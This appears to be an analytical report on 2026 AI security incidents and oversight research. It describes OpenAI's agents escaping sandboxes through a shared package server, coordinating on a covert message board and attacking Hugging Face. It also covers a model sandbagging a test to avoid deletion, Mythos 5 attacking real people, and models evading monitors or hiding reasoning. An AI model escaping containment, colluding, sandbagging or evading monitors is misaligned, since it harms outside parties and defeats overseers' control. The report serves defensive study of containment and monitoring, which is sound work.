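Installing more patches creates more chances for a mistake, even if each patch is fairly safe. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes a serious outage. An organization that installs 500 has a 39% chance of at least one outage, and one that installs 2,000 has an 86% chance. Hurrying probably makes each patch riskier as well. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports that former security officials have the same worry. Operators can install a patch on a few machines first and keep a way to undo it, but the other machines stay vulnerable in the meantime.

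Safer languages seem to help here too. Vander Stoep found that Google had to undo Rust changes to Android about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. Preventing memory errors also reduces the number of emergency patches.

Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the agency believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. So most victims needed to take well-known measures, such as installing existing patches, sooner and more consistently, rather than use AI to discover unknown flaws.

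This finding is limited because the NCSC can count only attacks that someone noticed, and attacks through unknown flaws are harder to notice. It also describes attackers using cheap, widely available models, and stronger ones are coming. A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the risk had changed for all organizations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw.

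The agency advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Such fast patching leaves little time for testing, which increases the risk of outages like those in November. Taking an unnecessary service off the internet blocks outside attackers from reaching its flaws directly, including flaws that nobody has found yet. It also gives the operator more time to test the next patch.

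## OpenAI's isolated test environments in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI relied on isolation from the internet to protect the outside world from models in training or testing. Its agents got past that isolation several times between May and July and again in September. After the July escape, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI carries out many of its models' actions in sandboxes, which *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, some of which had no internet access. The July tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software by exploiting a particular flaw. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block such work for ordinary customers. The main remaining safeguards were the isolation and the people monitoring it.

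### A shared package server

Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI made an exception to the isolation. It ran a server, using JFrog's Artifactory, that supplied software packages to the sandboxes so that agents could get them without contacting the internet themselves. The server had internet access to download new packages, so it was connected to both the sandboxes and the network the agents weren't allowed to reach.

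The exception was also broader than necessary. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many sandboxes shared server credentials that let agents write files as well as fetch packages. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege would have limited agents to fetching.

On May 8 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through a server it shared with other agents, and failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. OpenAI had meant most agents to work separately, but the server let them communicate without breaking into anything. By May 26 agents had also found a flaw that let them use the server to reach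 the internet.

A second exception, which let agents look things up on the web for some tasks, failed in the same month. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that agents discovered they could write to a small German programming wiki, although OpenAI had meant them only to read. They kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages. OpenAI's report describes how agents created a repository on Hugging Face on May 26 through another web access service, using access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

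### Missed warnings

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on the package server. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. Agents in the test were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Another team at OpenAI had already seen an agent use the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders responsible for security incidents did not realize how significant the message board was. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts these among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

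The agents kept control of the server until July 4, when the volume of their activity crashed it. Responders investigated on July 5, found the intrusion and took the server offline. They then removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and limited the requests agents could make.

The rebuilt server came online early on July 6. Three attempts to reach outside websites failed later that day, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again through another route in the same server. By that evening they had a new message board.

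The responders had closed the holes they knew about, as most organizations do after an intrusion, but that approach was poorly suited to attackers that could quickly find others. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model had been in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI also found that during one of its training runs, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their normal tools didn't work, and sometimes received rewards for it. In effect, the training had given the model practice at getting past this kind of isolation.

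### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

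Many agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up on a task. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The attack gained them nothing in either case, because they could already produce the required answers by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the additional check they were trying to pass.

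OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and their number probably mattered as much as their skill. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. One success lets out only one agent if the agents are isolated from each other, but it can let out all of them if they share a message board. Keeping agents from communicating is therefore a separate safeguard, even when none of them can reach the internet.

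On July 10 an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the board. Agents first obtained secrets from the company's internal systems on July 11. By July 13 they had run their own code on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Limited privileges contained some of the damage. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a server, but they worked only for that machine, and Hugging Face's systems rejected its requests for broader access.

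Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with the help of AI-based detection, and made it public on July 16. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's description of "tens of thousands of automated actions". Hugging Face also used AI to investigate, choosing a Chinese open model after commercial models refused its requests. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) emphasizes this part of the incident.

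OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual internal activity, and the next day investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It had detected the attack and begun responding days before OpenAI did, although its detection system didn't prevent the theft.

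### Exceptions and barriers

The table lists the main safeguards around the agents from May to July.

| Safeguard | State | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No direct internet connection | Present | Stopped a direct attempt on July 9 |
| Package server as the only way to get software | Present, with internet access | Agents got out through it in May and again in July |
| Web access for reading only | Present for some tasks | Agents wrote to outside sites |
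| Isolation of agents from one another | Intended, but not enforced on the shared server | Agents set up message boards |
| Separation between the sandbox and the machine running it | Present | Agents got past it on July 9 |
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Switched off for the tests | None |
| Monitors that read the models' reasoning | Not running on these tests | None |
| Security monitoring of the network | Present | Raised alerts, but staff did not stop the June test |

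The first two rows are the clearest comparison because the same agent tested both. On July 9 it took control of the machine running its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, even though the agent already controlled the machine behind them. The agent then reached the internet through the package server, which was an exception to those controls, so blocking the direct connection did not contain it.

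The failures were not limited to exceptions. Two agents separately broke through the barrier between a sandbox and its host machine. On July 19, agents used an already public Linux flaw in a similar breach of the machine that ran the package server. These barriers are complex software and can contain flaws, whereas a missing connection has no software to exploit. The network controls, which fell somewhere between the two, held during the July 9 attempt, but this does not prove that they always would.

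Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the incident mostly shows poor security engineering. OpenAI isolated its agents but gave them all access to one component with a network connection, which Horatau calls "just bad design". Security engineers have dealt with faulty sandboxes for over 30 years, and web browser designers assume that attackers will eventually break out of them. Horatau seems right about the design, since a shared server with internet access was a foreseeable risk, particularly in tests of hacking ability.

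But the agents' capability mattered too. They found several previously unknown flaws in the server, including after responders had repaired it, and others at Hugging Face. Less capable agents might not have gotten past the same bad design. A better design would have made capability matter less.

On July 19 the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI's report doesn't describe the agents using those credentials to disable the sensors, but a monitor whose credentials an attacker can read doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

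### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on the July evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the agents' early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

This is plausible because the agents were often open about what they were doing. One wrote that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then continued because it might help with the goal. A fairly simple monitor could have flagged that. The estimate also allows for a slow alert, since agents had regained internet access about three days before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face.

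The estimate is weaker evidence than a real test. OpenAI made it after the fact, and says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognizing this type of behavior. A monitor built before July might have missed more. The estimate also covers only whether the monitor would have raised an alert, not whether anyone would have stopped the test in response. The June alert had led responders to the message board almost two weeks before the breach, but the test continued.

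OpenAI's accounts of its earlier monitoring also differ somewhat. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, says the monitoring had focused on models used internally and on the most advanced training runs. The technical report, published eight days later, says it had focused on internal coding rather than research work. The difference matters because the research model learned some of its bad behavior in training.

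OpenAI left out other safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers' coding agents use. The models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the cases OpenAI tried. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way. It does suggest that a developer who removes safeguards to measure a dangerous ability needs stronger isolation for that test than for ordinary work.

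### New isolation and a 30-minute rule

On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access for the affected research environment. It then removed the package server from that environment. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model.

In August, OpenAI announced changes to both isolation and monitoring. It now required stronger sandboxes for any code written by a model and two separate layers of network control around high-risk work. These measures were meant to ensure that breaking into one sandbox or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. They work only if the layers are as independent as OpenAI intends, because two controls with the same administrator account, for example, could fail together.

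OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors check every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

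The rule resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults because uncertainty leads to a pause. In June the default had been to continue. If the new rule had applied then, the responders would have had little reason to let the test run, since they had already confirmed that the agents were using the server to move through the network. But the rule still depended on people. In August OpenAI was still developing tools to stop evaluations quickly across the company and a way to end them automatically if nobody answered a page.

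The events of July 19 show why speed is important. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes later, and created a new administrator account at 16:48. OpenAI stopped the tests after investigating the alert, and its responders were still removing the agents' accounts in the first hours of July 20. A procedure that allows half an hour to raise an alert and another to assess it could have stopped the agents before they read the secrets, if the alert had been classed as severe.

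The new safeguards required more computing and delayed other work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, compared with roughly 1% for Anthropic's latest conversation filters, which have a much narrower task. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many other projects were also waiting to move to the new environments.

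### The September escape

On September 20, a model in training again gained limited internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape in 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown system then failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning again.

The monitoring had improved a great deal since July, when agents had been on the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. But faster detection is only useful if something stops the model. On July 19 the agents took just over two and a half hours after the alert to read hundreds of secrets. The September model seems to have done much less, possibly because of its limited access or its aims rather than the monitoring.

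The failure of the automatic shutdown doesn't fully explain the delay. Under the August rule, people should have paused the run within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they could rule out a violation. The model ran for five times that long. Either the alert didn't receive the highest priority, or the people responsible were too slow or unable to stop the run.

A shutdown mechanism should be one of the easier safeguards to test. Engineers can trigger it on a harmless run and see whether the run ends, without having to anticipate how an attacker will behave, and they can repeat the test whenever the system changes. The mechanism should also work independently of the software it has to stop, as the Therac-20's beam circuits did. A false alarm could interrupt an expensive training run, so developers have a reason to leave the decision to stop a run to people. But a pause that saves the model's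 state should do far less damage than a breach.

Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safeguards before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI considers this standard an aspiration for now. For the shutdown system, the evidence could be fairly simple, such as a record of recent drills and how long each took.

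### Offline training and AI attackers

In October OpenAI removed the exception for live internet access. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. They would instead work in an offline environment, where agents can search and read pages from a stored copy of web content but can't reach live websites.

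An offline copy of the web is a much simpler safeguard than letting an agent read the live web while trying to prevent it from writing. Software that permits only reading has to decide which requests are harmless, and in May agents found requests that it wrongly allowed. An offline copy doesn't require that decision, and it protects outside websites even when no monitor recognizes an agent's actions as harmful.

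OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested the new isolation. It had teams of its strongest models, with inside information about the environment, search for ways out. They found three kinds of hole:

- ways to escape from the hardened virtual machines
- new paths to the internet
- ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

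These are the same kinds of failure that led to the July attack, so the redesign had not eliminated them by the time the tests began. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it was resuming frontier training with stronger defenses.

Here engineers used an adaptive tool to improve a fixed barrier. The AI attackers search widely and may fail thousands of times, but engineers need only one success to learn about a hole. Once they close it, the barrier blocks that route without having to recognize the agent trying it, whereas a monitor has to judge each attempt correctly.

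The attackers' similarity to the models they were testing is also an advantage, because a red team that thinks much like the model being contained is more likely to find the holes that model would find. Inside information makes the test stricter, and it is realistic because the agents in July shared what they learned about OpenAI's systems.

Anderson's objection to tiger teams still applies, since a search that finds no more holes doesn't prove that none are left. A later model may also be better at finding holes than the models that tested the barrier. Research environments also change constantly, and OpenAI's technical report warns that several unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. It recommends that AI agents keep testing the important boundaries. The barrier therefore stays secure only if someone repeats the tests after each change and before each more capable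 model is used.

Offline training can give agents an incentive to look for a way out of the sandbox if the stored copy of the web lacks something a task needs. The agent on May 8 began probing the package server because its task depended on files that the sandbox could not reach, and agents trained offline may face similarly impossible tasks. Developers can reduce this risk by checking that tasks are solvable offline and by rewarding agents for reporting impossible tasks.

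### Similar measures elsewhere and outside checks

Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On October 9 it reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic suspended access even though it considered the impact minimal. Sabin notes that Meta had also disclosed that one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

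Suspending access is quick and doesn't require anyone to understand why the model misbehaved. But it makes some tests less realistic, because an evaluation on stored pages can't fully show how an agent treats live services and the people who run them. Developers may eventually want to restore some access for this reason. That would create a new exception, and the events of May to July suggest that developers should have AI attackers test it first.

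By November, OpenAI was presenting isolation as the first of several layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes for models in research, close monitoring and alignment tests for models in internal use, and further protections against misuse once customers have access. The order makes sense because a model in research may not have finished its safety training, so its developer has less reason to rely on its behavior.

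Most public information about these safeguards comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its repairs work. Its description of the attack is more credible because it includes embarrassing details, such as the June decision to let the test continue. Hugging Face investigated separately and found the same stolen credentials and outside account that the agents had used, which supports part of OpenAI's description.

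METR's investigation is the main independent evidence, but it was narrow. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from July 7 to 13. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the report, though METR says that, with stated exceptions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) argues that the limits of the investigation are more alarming than the incident itself. That may be too strong, since METR still obtained evidence that outsiders rarely see. But the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, and it ended before the September escape and the move to offline training.

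## Weaker AI models overseeing stronger ones

OpenAI's agents in July often wrote openly about what they were doing, but a more capable model may give a monitor less evidence. Developers have no stronger model to monitor their newest one, and a second copy of it may share its blind spots or unwanted aims. An older model is easier to trust and cheaper to run, but it may not understand everything it reads. The value of monitoring therefore depends largely on how much weaker a monitor can be than the model it watches and still notice harm. AI control research, which studies how to use models safely even if they may be trying to cause harm, relies heavily on monitoring.

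### What a monitor reads

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor can use four main kinds of evidence:

- actions, such as the commands a model runs and the files it opens
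- outputs, such as the code or answers it delivers
- written reasoning, or chain of thought
- activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token.

Actions are the hardest type of evidence for a model to avoid leaving, because it can't steal a file without accessing it somehow. But the same action can be innocent or harmful. An agent that deletes a folder may be tidying up or destroying evidence, and its written reasoning often shows which. Activations don't depend on what the model chooses to write, but researchers can interpret only some of them. In a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews, UK AISI also listed a model's memory and training for honesty as sources of evidence.

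UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one leading model now typically monitors another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary network monitoring. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one such monitor, which OpenAI built with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reviewed the work of the company's internal coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people.

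A monitor that reviews an agent's session after it ends can't prevent harm during the session, but it doesn't slow the agent down and can read the session as a whole. A monitor that must approve each action can prevent harm, but its false positives interrupt legitimate work, and it may miss a series of actions that are harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company began monitoring whole sequences of actions after a long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered.

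### Scores, thresholds and false alerts

AI monitors often give a numerical score for how suspicious an agent's behavior is. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors scored each agent run from 0 to 1 for the probability that the agent was doing something other than its assigned task. METR then set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. For one pairing of monitor and agent, the threshold was 0.12. A lower threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more innocent ones.

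Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts if harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among 100 million actions, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 100,000 harmless ones, which is more than a thousand false alerts for each true one. For half of its alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in a million.

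Developers can instead have a slower, more careful monitor review the alerts. The table assumes that this second monitor confirms 95% of the true alerts, and that a person then spends five minutes on each alert that remains.

| Setup, for 100 million actions | Harmful actions caught | False alerts | False alerts per true one | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 95 of 100 | 100,000 | 1,050 | 8,300 |
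| Second monitor dismisses 90% of false alerts | 90 of 100 | 10,000 | 110 | 840 |
| Second monitor dismisses 99% of false alerts | 90 of 100 | 1,000 | 11 | 91 |

Because the second monitor reviews only about one action in a thousand, it can be a model that is expensive to run. Anthropic's conversation filters use two stages for the same reason. But the second monitor receives only cases that already looked suspicious, so it will probably make more mistakes than it would on ordinary actions, especially if it is similar to the first monitor. A harmful action also escapes if either monitor clears it, whereas in defense in depth it would have to get past both. Developers can partly compensate by lowering the first monitor's threshold for flagging actions, since a false alert at that stage only leads to a second review.

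A monitor has more chances to catch harm that takes many actions. If an attack needs five suspicious actions and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each one, it will flag at least one of them 97% of the time. This assumes that the monitor's errors are independent, which is usually not the case.

Catch rates are also difficult to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful actions a monitor has missed. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false positives, and then checked it against cases that people had found by hand. It still treated the resulting counts as a lower bound. METR's 5% threshold also makes its monitors look better than they would in many real settings. At that rate, a company with 100,000 innocent runs a day would get 5,000 false alerts a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts, but the monitor would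 also catch fewer harmful actions.

### Four oversight games

Scalable oversight is the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an attacker. In one of the games, Debate, two models act as attackers and argue opposite sides of a question, and the overseer judges.

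Every model received two Elo ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as attacker. Elo ratings come from chess and predict who will win. If the overseer's rating is O and the attacker's is A, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the attacker wins half the time. Its chance of winning falls to 24% if the attacker is rated 200 points higher, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

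Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model rated 400 points above another there should win about ten of every eleven such comparisons. But a 400-point gap in general ratings can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, depending on how much general ability helps each side. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseer's general rating is 400 points below that of the model it oversees.

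| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who improved with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify one hidden enemy | Both sides, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Mainly the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides, attackers faster | 10.0% |
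| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping a fictional company | Mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest rate in the table, but at 51.7% it is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games. Wargames has the lowest rate even though stronger attackers did no better than weak ones, presumably because the game favors the attacker from the start. Making the overseer more capable helps in such a game, but changing the game in the overseer's favor could help more.

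Engels and colleagues expected skill to stop rising once a model plays a game perfectly. They tested this with a simple game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models improved until they found the best strategy, after which further ability did not help. An oversight task that could be done perfectly at a similarly low level of ability would not need an ever more capable overseer. The estimates for the four oversight games assume that skill has no upper limit.

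### Oversight in several steps

The estimates also assume that developers can use intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a game favors the overseer, who wins 50% of the time against a model 400 points stronger in general ability and 76% of the time against one 200 points stronger. Overseeing the 400-point-stronger model directly then succeeds 50% of the time, while going through one intermediate model halfway between them succeeds 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. With three smaller steps, the success rate falls to 56%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If the game favors the attacker even at equal ability, a single step seems to be best. The success rates in the table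 already use the best number of steps for each game.

If each round of oversight succeeds 99% of the time and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 69 rounds.

The percentages from these games are poor predictions for any real system. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, but a model that had learned to deceive in training might be much better at it. Their backdoors were often obvious to people, while real ones may span several files. In Wargames, another AI model narrated the story and decided whether the escape succeeded. In 12% of the games it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate, so the outcomes may depend as much on the narrator's habits as on the players. The method also treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one overseer misses may make the next overseer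 less reliable. The differences between the games are more informative than the percentages, because they show that the same gap in ability can matter a great deal in one task and little in another.

### Agents with a hidden side task

METR's January 2026 experiments are closer to real monitoring. METR gave each agent one of six ordinary tasks, such as finding an election result, and one of nine shorter side tasks to complete without alerting the monitor. It measured general ability by time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time.

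Detection rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. When monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, the ratio between the monitor's and agent's time horizons helped predict how often an agent succeeded unnoticed. These results come from real agent tasks instead of games, and they agree with Engels and colleagues' general result that the gap in ability matters.

Monitors often identified an odd action but didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag. Clearer instructions might partly correct this failure of judgment. The strongest monitors mostly failed when the side task left very little visible trace, and METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could be expected to catch those cases.

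METR calls this early work. The set of tasks was small, and most agents behaved very suspiciously because nobody had trained them for the side tasks. An agent with practice might do much better, but so might a monitor with better instructions.

### Why a weaker monitor can work

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with the factors of an RSA key. The game Backdoor Code has a similar asymmetry, because the attacker has to keep the program working, add a flaw that can be triggered and avoid suspicion, while the overseer only has to become suspicious. Even the strongest attackers won barely more than half their games against the weakest overseers. The estimate that overseers succeed 10% of the time at a 400-point gap therefore presumably depends on extending the fitted trends beyond the games played.

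Stronger attackers won more often in that game mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among the backdoors that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the overseer. This is encouraging for oversight, but the advantage of checking work over producing it varies between tasks. Reviewing a large change to an unfamiliar program can take as much understanding as writing it.

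A weaker monitor may also have better information, such as access to the reasoning of the model it monitors. METR's monitors caught GPT-5 in 52% of its successful side tasks when they saw only its actions, and the same monitors caught it in 80% when they could also read its reasoning. Access to reasoning helped much less against Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that reasoning, or because the monitors already caught that model very often. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on OpenAI's tests, also found that monitors do better with reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

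This advantage lasts only while models need to write down their reasoning and can't easily control what it reveals. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, found that leading models had little of that control. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this kind of oversight might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

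### Reasoning that models no longer write down

By December the advantage was shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports UK AISI's tests of new models and concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The tests used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't detect a plan the model never writes down, but an operation as large as the one in July would probably still leave a great deal in writing.

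Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to. They still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and the study does not report how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another test, UK AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. A newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore block some attempts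 and make others easier for a monitor to catch, because escaping it requires more conspicuous behavior.

Some of the decline seems to be a side effect of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity (better prediction of text) and to some changes in model design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI regards unwritten reasoning and this control as imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) argues that developers should publish the relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning in their own models. Developers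 can't easily stop improving text prediction to preserve monitorability, because it is the main objective of pretraining.

Developers could choose designs that keep more of the reasoning visible, but competition discourages this. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, has warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice turns the request that developers evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

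Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't directly learning to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had first made harder to monitor, and it also helped with models they hadn't altered in this way. These results suggest that developers can slow or partly reverse the decline in monitorability. They don't yet establish that the method would work on a model like Astra, which can do much more without writing out its reasoning.

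### Models that suspect a test

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming both safer and harder to monitor. If so, weaker monitoring might matter less, but developers judge a model's safety largely by testing it, and models increasingly recognize tests.

UK AISI reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Mentioning the possibility doesn't mean that a model acts on it. To examine this more directly, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading activations review transcripts from the company's own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the evidence connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36%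 for three earlier models. An AI judge assigned these scores, so they are rough. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

A model that expects consequences may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may hide what it can do. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 found a note stating that models with high scores on a chemistry test would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed. Developers' estimates of how often a monitor catches misbehavior may also be wrong, because they come from tests in which models are made to misbehave, and models may behave differently elsewhere. 凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI found that models sometimes changed their behavior depending on whether a monitor was watching.

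A model that believes nothing is real may also behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly pronounced in Mythos 5.

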